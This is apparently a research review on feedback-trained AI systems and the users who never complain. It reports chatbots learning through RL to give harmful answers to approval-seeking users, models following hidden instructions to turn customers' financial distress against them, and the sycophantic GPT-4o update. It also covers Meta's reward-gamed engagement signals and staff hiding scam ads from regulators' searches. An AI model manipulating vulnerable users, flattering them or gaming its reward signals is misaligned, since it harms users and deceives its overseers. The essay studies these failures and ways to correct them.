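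*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and others (2026) that gives more direct evidence of misplaced approval. Participants talked to AI advisers with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The simulated users are therefore plausible in this respect, although nobody has shown that a deployed model learned from such ratings which users to mislead.

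### Do larger models behave better?

Williams and colleagues also trained three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior increased in all of them. Every user in these runs was gameable, so the results don't show whether larger models are better at singling people out.

In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more it encouraged harmful behavior, or endorsed the user's politics, with gameable users than with others.

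In the therapy setting, larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The rank correlation between size and the largest gap during training was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap. In the other two settings, larger models tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. With only 11 models, the politics result is fragile, and leaving out one model could reduce that correlation to 0.12.

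To find out why larger models did worse in the advice setting but better in the therapy setting, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. When they told the chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer tended to do worse. But larger models did clearly better only once the notes openly described users' vulnerability and the two groups of users no longer differed in writing style.

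Larger models seem to respond more carefully when told that someone is vulnerable, but also to be better at picking up an approval-seeking tone and exploiting it. That is bad news if the clue to a user's silence is how they write. (The researchers had a language model rewrite messages from only one of the two groups, so the trained models may have picked up traces of the rewriting as well as the tone.)

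The protection came from safety training, not size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training developed gaps in the therapy setting about as large as those of the smallest chatbots. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five answers to the same prompt and reinforced those that scored better than the rest. If all five are safe, the model has no harmful answer to learn from. Williams and colleagues instead trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations from a large pool, so one rare harmful answer could become a positive example.

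Tests before training poorly predicted the gaps that appeared afterward. Three of the larger models started with no gaps and ended with large ones. Most of the safety benchmarks examined were also poor predictors, though a sycophancy benchmark did predict the gaps in the advice setting.

The follow-up has the same main limitation as the original, because a language model again supplied the ratings. Three people checked 150 of the answers, and their judgments of harm matched the AI judge's about as closely as they matched one another's. This agreement supports the measure of harm, but not the assumption about how real users would rate the answers.

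Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models, several of them much newer, but gave them instructions instead of training them on feedback. In one case, an airline customer who had said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without special instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

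Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option the company wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. Many current models can therefore use a customer's vulnerability against them, but at least one largely doesn't follow instructions to push the worse option. It is unknown whether training that rewarded pushing that option would change this model's behavior.

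Across the nine open models, customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were slightly less likely to have their situation used against them than customers who claimed to know it well. This doesn't fit the idea that models target whoever is least likely to notice. But the measure counts only replies that mention the customer's situation as a reason to accept the offer, and a model could push an uninformed customer just as hard without mentioning their lack of knowledge.

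### False approval and silence

The therapy experiment met most of the conditions for targeting. The model could recognize a group of users, nothing prevented it from treating them differently, and it tried harmful answers often enough to learn from them. But the reward for harming gameable users came from their approval, which silent users don't give.

Suppose a thumbs-up adds 1 to the reward, a thumbs-down subtracts 1, and silence leaves it unchanged. In one version of the system, harmful answers also add 0.5 because they save the company money. The numbers are made up, and each user reacts the same way every time.

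| User | Reaction to a good answer | Reaction to a harmful answer | Reward gained by harm, feedback only | Reward gained by harm, with savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | +2 | +2.5 |
| Ordinary | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | −2 | −1.5 |
| Silent | None | None | 0 | +0.5 |

When feedback is the only training signal, it rewards the system for harming gameable users but gives it no incentive to treat silent users either well or badly. How the system treats silent users will depend on its earlier training and on whom they resemble. Those who write like gameable users may get the same harmful answers, while those who write like ordinary users may be treated well, for the same reason that vocal customers protect silent ones under a pooled policy.

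Once the reward includes the savings, harming silent users also raises the reward, though less than harming gameable ones. The system can learn this from few reactions by silent users, because it can record the savings in every conversation. This assumes that conversations without feedback stay in the training data. If the company drops them, the system is more likely to neglect silent users than to target them.

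Hiding a failed booking is closer to the problem of missing complaints, because the chatbot avoids bad ratings by keeping users from noticing the failure. But none of those users could see the error, so the chatbot had no group of less observant users to single out. The therapy setting had different groups of users, but they differed in what they approved of, not in how readily they complained. Seven-eighths of conversations in the experiment produced no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only because their ratings were middling. The experiment had no users who hated an answer but stayed silent because they saw no point in complaining.

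None of these experiments varies how often equally dissatisfied users complain. Researchers could do so by adapting the same setup to refunds. Two groups of users would want the same things and give the same ratings, but the researchers would delete 98% of one group's negative ratings before training and half of the other's. They would run the experiment once with a reward for saving money and once without it. If the model came to refuse refunds to the group with more deleted ratings more often than before, but only when it was rewarded for saving money, that would be evidence of targeting and not just neglect.

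## What happened in products that learn from user reactions

The evidence from deployed products is less clear than that from experiments. Companies that train on users' reactions seldom publish more than averages, so it is hard to tell how any one group of users fared. The available evidence comes from a company's account of its own mistake, a technical paper, internal documents that journalists have seen, and a dispute between law professors.

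| Case | What the company optimized | Whose reactions were missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Several rewards, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down | People who pressed neither button, or regretted the advice later | More flattery in general |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024–25 | Annotators' preferences, with a small role for users' reactions | People who didn't react | More use on average, with signs of neglect for Hindi speakers |
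| Meta's scam ads, reported in 2025 | Clicks and revenue | Victims who didn't report, and most who did | More scam ads for people who had clicked on them |
| Sellers that score customers | Keeping valuable and vocal customers | Customers whom the seller expects to stay quiet | Better treatment for vocal customers, on an unknown scale |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

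OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company already trained its models on a mixture of rewards. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

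A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward takes off 1 point for a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points. With either change alone, a flattering answer still loses 0.4 points and training discourages it, but with both it gains 0.2 points and training encourages it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much weight each reward had, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

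According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That can be true even if users never give a thumbs-down to most bad answers. A thumbs-up also stays in the data even if the user later regrets the advice.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. But when the reward and the test both rely on thumbs ratings, both miss people who never give them. Usage data do include these people, but people may well use a chatbot more when it flatters them.

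Other checks could have caught the problem, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over bad behavior even when users' reactions look good. All three could help silent users, because a tester can object to an answer that its recipient enjoyed or ignored. OpenAI also said it might let volunteers try some models early, but this is less likely to help silent users, since people who volunteer to give feedback are probably more vocal than most.

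The update made the model more flattering overall, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it targeted particular users. The company withdrew it partly because of user feedback. Since everyone was using the same version, the withdrawal also protected people who had enjoyed the flattery or said nothing about it, much as vocal customers protect silent ones under a pooled policy. If the model had flattered only people who welcomed it, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice.

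GPT-4o could adapt to its users because it had their messages and sometimes memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To find out whether the model had learned to target certain users, OpenAI would have had to compare the model's answers to the same question when it was given different memories.

### Why Meta distrusted its users' thumbs

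Meta became wary of thumb ratings while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of these chatbots. The main reward came from a model trained on the preferences of paid annotators. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as sending a heart, giving a thumb rating, writing feedback or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

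The team concluded that these predictions should not be used directly as a reward, because a chatbot could raise them without giving better replies. One reason was that people often left clarifying questions unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on those ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions, even though a good answer may depend on asking one first.

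People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction model learned to give high scores to pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

Another bias arose because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by kind of conversation. Romantic role-play, for example, had a very different ratio from requests for images. Suppose 90% of reactions are thumbs up in one kind of conversation, 80% are thumbs down in another, and both kinds receive equally many reactions. A model can then predict 85% of reactions correctly just by recognizing the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply. A chatbot trained on such predictions would earn more reward if it could make other conversations resemble the popular kind.

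Finally, the prediction models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A cheerful user may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and an annoyed one may ignore a good reply.

Comparing thumbs ratings only between replies at similar points in the same kind of chat could remove some of these biases. It wouldn't help with users who react to a bad reply by leaving without rating it.

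Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did use predicted hearts as a direct reward, and their chatbot received more hearts. But a chatbot can receive more hearts without becoming better.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. But a reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of active users barely changed and use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This failure came from optimizing too hard for a learned reward, which can happen with any reward, so it is weak evidence against thumbs in particular.

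In the end, the team used only two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and only to help choose training examples. Existing models write several replies to a message, and the highest-scoring reply becomes an example if its score is high enough. This limits how much a flawed score can distort the chatbot's behavior, because the chatbot learns only from replies that existing models can already produce.

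Continuing the conversation has an advantage over thumbs ratings as a signal because every user either continues or stops, but it is unclear what stopping means. It counts as a bad sign in Meta's measure, even if a satisfied user has just gone to bed, but as a success in Fin's assumed resolutions.

Meta's measure of "engagement depth" can also miss people who leave, because it averages use only among people who used the product at all during the test. Suppose 50 people chat for ten minutes each and another 50 for two minutes, an average of six. If a new version drives away half of the light users, the average rises to 7.3 minutes, although nobody is chatting more. Meta guards against this by also measuring "engagement breadth", which includes people who stayed away, so it would fall in this example. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on both measures.

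Those averages don't reveal whether every group benefited, and Hindi speakers had a problem of their own. The chatbots often answered Hindi messages in English or added translations that nobody had requested. The reward model itself favored English replies to Hindi messages, so optimizing it harder could have made the problem worse. After the team gave it corrective examples and retrained the chatbot, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard set of tests. (The 75% is therefore not the rate that ordinary Hindi speakers experienced.)

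This looks more like neglect than targeting. Missing reactions may not have caused it, but they could easily have prolonged it. Meta built the fix from failures in real conversations. If Meta had looked only at conversations with a thumbs-down, it would have missed every failure that Hindi speakers hadn't marked with one.

Meta's process can include silent users in the training data because it samples conversations for variety, whether or not the user reacted. It also limits each character to 3% of the sampled conversations. Annotators then judge the replies mainly on how engaging they are, so they might favor a reply that keeps a lonely person chatting late into the night.

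### Clicks on scam ads

Meta's advertising system learns from clicks, which users don't intend as feedback. A Reuters series from November and December 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion ads a day that had clear signs of fraud. According to another, these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

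According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to each user's interests. A click shows that an ad got someone's attention, but not what happened afterward. If someone clicked on an ad for a fake investment, lost their savings and told nobody, the system may register only an interest in investing.

If we treat clicks as the reward, this case fits the definition of targeting better than the others do. The system shows more harmful ads to people with a certain feature, their past clicks, because they are more likely to click again. It can do this without information about which ads are scams. But it selects people who respond to scams, whether or not they complain, so they resemble gameable users more than silent ones. Reuters also doesn't report how many more scam ads these people saw.

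Complaining often achieved little. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about messages (not ads) from fraudsters, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. These users had noticed the fraud, blamed the right party and spoken up, but g, the share of reports that got through, was only 0.04. Complaint propensity therefore could not have exceeded 4%, even if every victim had sent a report. Meta hoped to reduce the share it ignored or wrongly rejected to 75%, which would have raised that limit to 25%.

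In one case, scammers hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that friends and colleagues had sent Meta more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000, and the scammers had defrauded at least four others.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the company fought scams aggressively. One document had projected that scams and other banned ads would bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He did not give Reuters a corrected figure. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

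In the months after Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more for ads, testing found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, according to Stone. Reports may have fallen because people gave up on reporting scams, so the revenue figure is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

Government pressure had more effect on Meta than user complaints did. A 2024 strategy document proposed focusing on countries where Meta feared that regulators would soon act. Taiwan later required platforms to verify the identity of all advertisers, and Meta complied after Taiwan threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it.

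But the advertising system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue had been rerouted, and "This would go for harm as well." The result resembles a conditional policy in which countries take the place of users. Pressure from Taiwan exposed some people elsewhere to more scams, whereas under a pooled policy it would have protected people there too. Stone denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to, and said the company had set targets for reducing scams worldwide.

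Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads, to see how well the company was tackling scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

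Stone replied that this was not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. Users did benefit from those deletions. But if staff first remove the ads that match popular searches, anyone who runs those searches will see a bigger improvement than users experience. People did this by hand, but a system rewarded for good results on a predictable check could learn to do much the same.

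### Sellers who predict who will complain

Many companies have good reason not to annoy their most vocal customers, and other customers may benefit. Arbel and Shapira (2020) argue in *Theory of the Nudnik* that a few persistent complainers keep sellers honest for everyone. These customers, whom they call nudniks after a Yiddish word for a nag, will spend hours on a small overcharge that most people would let go.

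Arbel and Shapira's *Consumer Activism* (2020), a companion article, describes Ben Edelman, a Harvard professor whom a restaurant overcharged by $4. Edelman demanded $12, reported the restaurant to a regulator and drew public ridicule. Five years later, the researchers checked the same order and found that the online prices were correct. One case is weak evidence, and the restaurant might have updated its website without his complaint, but later customers did get accurate prices.

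Arbel and Shapira's argument depends on the seller not knowing in advance who will complain. Such a seller can serve everyone well, or serve everyone badly and try to pacify the nudniks once they object. They think waiting for objections is usually too risky, because by then the nudnik may have posted a review or filed a lawsuit. The safest choice is then to serve everyone well.

A hypothetical example shows what changes when a seller can predict complaints. Suppose the seller has 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are nudniks. Good service costs an extra $5 per customer, and each nudnik who gets bad service does $1,000 of damage.

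| What the seller does | Cost of good service | Damage from nudniks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves everyone badly | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Serves everyone well | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Serves 1,000 flagged customers well, including 80 nudniks | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Serves only the nudniks well | $500 | $0 | $500 |

Without predictions, the seller serves everyone well. With a fairly crude score that flags a tenth of customers, including 80 of the 100 nudniks, the seller can halve its costs by serving the other 9,000 customers badly. Each missed nudnik is expensive, so the score is worth using only if it flags at least 55 of them. If it flags only 50, the total cost is $55,000, which is more than the cost of serving everyone well.

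Arbel and Shapira warn that sellers increasingly use such predictions to appease nudniks or avoid selling to them. This turns a pooled policy into a conditional one, so quiet customers lose the protection that vocal customers had given them.

A chatbot may also make it less risky for a company to wait for customers to object before paying them, as in the refund example. Arbel and Shapira worry about complaints that are already public when the seller learns of them. But a customer arguing with a chatbot complains to the company first, so the company can pay before the customer goes elsewhere.

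### Who gains when vocal customers do

Furth-Matzkin (2021), in *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism*, accepts much of this account but objects that it doesn't consider who the nudniks are. If they tend to be richer and better educated, companies that appease them will give more to people who are already better off.

The research that Furth-Matzkin cites mostly supports this, but some of it is weak. In a study of 225 hotel customers in Hong Kong, almost 70% of those classed as complainers had a university degree, compared with 12% of the others. But the customers reported how likely they would be to complain, not what they had done. A study of consumers in 12 European countries found that less educated and older people were less likely to recognize a service failure or to complain about it. Raval, who could count the victims in nine fraud cases, found more complaints per victim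 in richer areas but no clear effect of education. The objection is therefore better supported for income than for education.

Furth-Matzkin also interviewed people who had worked in shops around Chicago. A former rug store clerk recalled waiving the $100 delivery fee for some customers who asked. The clerk remembered them as mostly white baby boomers and said Black customers typically didn't ask. This is one person's memory, but it illustrates how a shop can limit a concession to customers who ask for it without having to predict who they will be.

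Furth-Matzkin points out that even when complaints lead a company to change its service for everyone, the changes may suit the complainers' tastes. Suppose a chatbot's most vocal users are experts who complain about long explanations. If the company shortens every answer, beginners lose explanations they needed. Vocal users' complaints protect quieter users from faults that everyone dislikes, such as an overcharge, but much less from faults that only the quieter users notice.

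In *Consumer Activism*, Arbel and Shapira argue that people shouldn't overstate concerns of this kind, partly because sellers have limited power to favor complainers after the fact. This argument is good when sellers can't predict complaints but much weaker when they can. Arbel and Shapira acknowledge that prediction reduces the discipline that nudniks (persistent complainers) impose on sellers.

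Complaining can also backfire. Furth-Matzkin notes evidence that some Airbnb hosts refuse guests who tend to write negative reviews. She expects sellers to turn away persistent complainers mainly when those customers bring in little money. A poor customer who complains often might therefore fare worse than one who says nothing.

It is not known how common this kind of scoring is. Furth-Matzkin describes companies that estimate how valuable a customer is, how likely the customer is to criticize them and how many people would listen. One study of Twitter found that customers' online influence had become an important factor in which complaints brands dealt with first, but those customers had already complained. Furth-Matzkin writes that companies increasingly use such scores, but doesn't estimate how many do or how accurately the scores predict complaints.

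### AI agents that handle refunds

AI agents could make a conditional policy cheaper, because the system that talks to a customer can also decide what to offer. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (December 1, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business had added such agents to its customer-service software. The launch is not evidence that any customer has been treated unfairly, and predicting who will return a product is different from predicting who will complain about a refusal. But a company that records refunds, refusals and complaints in one system has most of the data it would need to train a system to predict complaints.

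Patients rarely appeal when insurers deny their claims, so if a company trained such an agent on appeals, the agent might get very little feedback about its mistakes.

From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This should help people who want to argue with the chatbot more than people who believe it when it wrongly refuses them.

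## Estimating silence and reweighting the data

If some customers rarely complain, a company can give each of their complaints more weight. Suppose the shop in the refund example knows that a silent customer has a 2% chance of complaining about a wrongful refusal. Each complaint from such a customer then represents about 50 wrongful refusals, so the shop can count it 50 times. A vocal customer has a 50% chance of complaining, so the shop can count each of their complaints twice. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, gives each complaint a weight of 1/c, where c is the customer's chance of complaining.

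If a wrongly refused customer complains with probability c, and the complaint is weighted by 1/c, then each refusal adds c × 1/c = 1 to the weighted count on average. The weighted count therefore equals, on average, the number of wrongful refusals, even if customers differ greatly in how readily they complain, as long as every customer's c is above zero.

In the training reward, a weighted complaint subtracts L/c instead of L. Wrongly refusing a customer then changes the reward by

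B − c × (L/c) = B − L

With B = 1 and L = 5, refusing any customer lowers the reward by 4 when the correct weights are applied. Without the weights, refusing a silent customer raised the reward by 0.9. The correct weights would therefore remove the incentive to target silent customers, even if the system could identify them perfectly.

The method is old in survey research. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought it to recommender systems, where people mostly rate movies they like. In one test, the researchers started with a complete table of movie ratings and revealed only about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star movies, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star movies. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars.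 Averaging over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted averages matched the true errors, but the researchers knew the right weights because they had chosen each rating's chance of appearing.

### Noise, wrong weights and false complaints

If the system refuses all 100 silent customers, the shop can expect two complaints, and weighting each by 50 would give the correct count of 100. But there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that nobody complains, making the weighted count zero. One complaint would give an estimate of 50 refusals, and four would give 200. The typical error is about 70 refusals in either direction. If the system refused all 900 vocal customers, the typical error would be only about 30.

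Training on small batches of conversations makes the noise worse. About two-thirds of batches with 20 refused silent customers contain no complaint, so the refusals are rewarded in most batches, while an occasional complaint subtracts 250 points at once. The average is still right, but engineers commonly cap extreme values to keep training stable, and a cap can undo the correction. In this example, refusing silent customers raises the reward whenever the cap keeps the weight on their complaints below 10.

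The weights can also be wrong, but weights that are too rough for measuring harm may still be good enough for training. If the silent customers' c is really 0.01, a weight of 50 gives only half the true number of refusals. But refusing them would still change the reward by 1 − 0.01 × 250 = −1.5, so the system would learn to pay them. It would go back to refusing them only if c were below 0.004.

Reweighting can't help customers whose c is zero, because they send no complaints to weight. Schnabel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every rating has some chance of appearing. The average c can be above zero even when many customers never complain. Suppose 10 of the 100 silent customers have a 20% chance of complaining and the other 90 never complain. The average c is still 2%, and a weight of 50 still gives the right total on average. But if the system learns to recognize the 90, it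 can refuse them without being penalized.

Weighting also increases the effect of complaints from people the system didn't harm. Vocal customers with invalid claims complain 30% of the time when the system turns them down. Refusing them changes the reward by −0.5 without weights and by −2 with a weight of 2. The system would pay even silent customers with invalid claims if just one in 200 of them complained about a refusal. The weights thus move the system toward paying everyone who asks, though a shop may accept that.

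### Why complaints can't reveal c

The shop can't learn the 2% from its complaints, because a few harms that people report often look the same as many harms they report rarely. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves a version of this for problems that residents report to a city.

Recommender systems have an easier task, because their data show which movie ratings are missing. A customer who has a problem but doesn't complain leaves the same record as one who has no problem. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies this kind of gap in US government records, which often include medical claims for people with public insurance but not for people with private insurance. A zero in these records can mean that someone had no treatment or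 that a private insurer paid for it. The paper finds that standard methods for missing data generally fail here, because they require knowing which values are missing.

Adding a thumbs-up button doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, and users always rate honestly. As Morandi and Viswanathan point out, that gives two equations with three unknowns: the share of good interactions, how often users rate good ones, and how often they rate bad ones. All of these combinations fit equally well:

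| Good interactions | Chance that users rate a good one | Chance that users rate a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 33.3% |

Without further assumptions, the ratings show only that between 5% and 90% of the interactions were good.

False complaints add another unknown. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) considers how to infer a group's rate of harm from how often its members file reports. Suppose a group files 1.5 times as many reports per person as the whole population. If members who suffered harm report at twice the population's average rate, and the others report at the average rate, then half the group suffered harm. If harmed members instead report at six times the average rate, then 10% of the group did.

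Comparing groups can take less information than counting harms. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) assumes that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have a condition, regardless of group, and that under-reporting within each group doesn't depend on symptoms. If one group's records show the condition half as often as another's among patients with the same symptoms, the difference must then come from under-reporting. Correcting for this difference shows how much more common the condition is in one group than another, even if the total number of cases remains unknown.

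The shop could apply this idea to refused customers who had a valid receipt. Suppose 25% of the vocal ones complain and 1% of the silent ones do. If the refusals were wrong equally often in both groups, the silent customers' c is a twenty-fifth of the vocal customers'. Counting a silent customer's complaint 25 times and a vocal customer's once would make the penalty for refusing either one 1.5.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes the system treats similar cases equally. If the system has already learned to wrongly refuse silent customers twice as often as others in cases that look the same on paper, their complaints will be twice as common as the method expects. The method will then overestimate how readily they complain and give them half the weight they need.

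### Lists of known victims

Raval could estimate how readily people complain because the nine fraud cases came with lists of victims. He used those estimates to predict the number of victims per complaint in each zip code, which served as a weight, scaled so that the median zip code has a weight of 1.

Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19, so the correction is small for most places. The median weight for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97. Around Los Angeles, each complaint from Malibu or Santa Monica counts as less than one, while each complaint from South Central or East LA counts as more than two.

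Raval then applied the weights to all fraud-related complaints in the national database in 2015. Before weighting, areas that were almost entirely Black had a complaint rate 30% to 40% higher than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied victimization rate was about 3.5 times that of areas with no Black residents. Almost entirely Hispanic areas had about half the complaint rate of areas with no Hispanic residents before weighting, but an implied victimization rate about 10% higher after weighting.

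These figures depend on the assumption that people complain about other frauds as they did about these nine. The nine differ a lot, which makes the assumption more reasonable, but a regulator who used the weights for complaints about chatbots would have much less reason to make it. The weights are also relative. A weight of 1 for the median zip code doesn't mean that every victim there complained, so the weighted total is still far below the number of victims.

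Each weight is an average over everyone who lives in an area, which limits how large it can get. In the refund example, a weight of 2 would do little for the silent customers, who need a weight of at least 10, and it would also count their most vocal neighbors' complaints twice.

Raval suggests that online retailers could use the same approach, because they know who bought a product and who complained. But most of a retailer's customers had orders that went fine, whereas all the customers in the fraud cases were victims. An AI company would have a better list if it discovered a specific fault, such as a wrong return deadline that its chatbot had given to 10,000 customers. It could check how many of them in each group had complained and estimate c for that kind of error.

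### Repeated reports of one incident

Several people may report the same fallen tree, and Liu and colleagues use these repeated reports to estimate how readily people in a neighborhood report problems. The first report shows that the incident exists, so the rate of later reports shows how quickly people report a real problem.

In their model, reports about an open incident arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ. The researchers start counting after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days. The estimate is

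λ = number of repeated reports / total time observed

Suppose a city observes three fallen branches for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report, and receives two, zero and one further reports. That makes three reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so people take 20 days on average to report such a branch for the first time. The chance that a branch lies there for 30 days without a report is e^(−0.05 × 30), or 22%, so c is 78% for that kind of incident.

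The count has to leave out the first report, since incidents without one never enter the data. The stopping time can depend on the reports so far, which matters because cities tend to inspect sooner when many people call, but it can't depend on later reports. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would count zero repeats everywhere.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 220,000 service requests about New York's street trees and over 900,000 reports in Chicago. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average delay of 2.2 days before the first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less visible problem with roots or sidewalks, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. When they compared smaller areas, they found that reports of similar incidents arrived about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in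 Queens.

New York neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents reported problems faster. In both cities, neighborhoods with more Black residents reported them more slowly, which agrees with Raval's results for fraud. But New York neighborhoods with more Hispanic residents reported tree problems slightly faster, whereas Raval found fewer complaints per victim in Hispanic areas. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a group that rarely complains about one kind of problem rarely complains about others.

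The number of reported incidents per tree is a simpler measure, but it would have given different results. Neighborhoods where it was higher had, if anything, slightly *lower* estimated reporting rates, perhaps because their trees were in worse condition.

The comparisons between places are more trustworthy than the delays in days. Many incidents received no repeated reports, so the model includes a 66% chance that an incident would get none, whatever its reporting rate. The delays are based on the reporting rate alone. Without that 66% chance, the model gave similar differences between types of incident.

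The method works for public problems that several people can report independently. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. A wrongly refused refund is also private, because only one customer can report it. A faulty help article that misleads hundreds of customers is more like a fallen tree, because many people can report it. The researchers mention software bugs as a possible application.

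Even then, the method measures how quickly someone in an area reports a problem. One persistent neighbor can get a tree removed for a whole street of people who never call the city. The researchers had access to anonymized caller records and removed repeated calls by the same person, but a high reporting rate can still come from a few different callers. This hardly matters for trees, since everyone benefits from the removal, but it matters a great deal if the company pays only the customers who complain.

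### Borrowing response rates from elsewhere

A company could also use outside knowledge of how often people rate good and bad interactions. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this with answers that GPT-4 had scored, counting the 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and simulated users who rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones, depending on the topic.

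Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations raised the estimate to 38%, still about 25 points too low, because dissatisfied users were over-represented within each topic. The estimate rose to 55% when the statistical model included rough information about how often users rate answers, which was about 7% of the time for good answers and about 2.5 times as often for bad ones. Four versions of the model without this information were off by 22 to 33 points, including one that was too high, at 85%.

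The gain depended on how biased the ratings were. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Most that users in a topic favor rating bad answers | Raw average | Weighted by topic | With outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (no such bias) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points across these settings, but that range excludes the two milder ones. When there was no bias to correct, the outside knowledge made the estimate worse because it built an expectation of bias into the model.

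The test also favored the method. The simulator drew the response rates for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, and the researchers gave the model the average of that range, 7%. At the 10:1 setting, the model's 95% range contained the true value in all 50 trials, but it was typically about 40 points wide.

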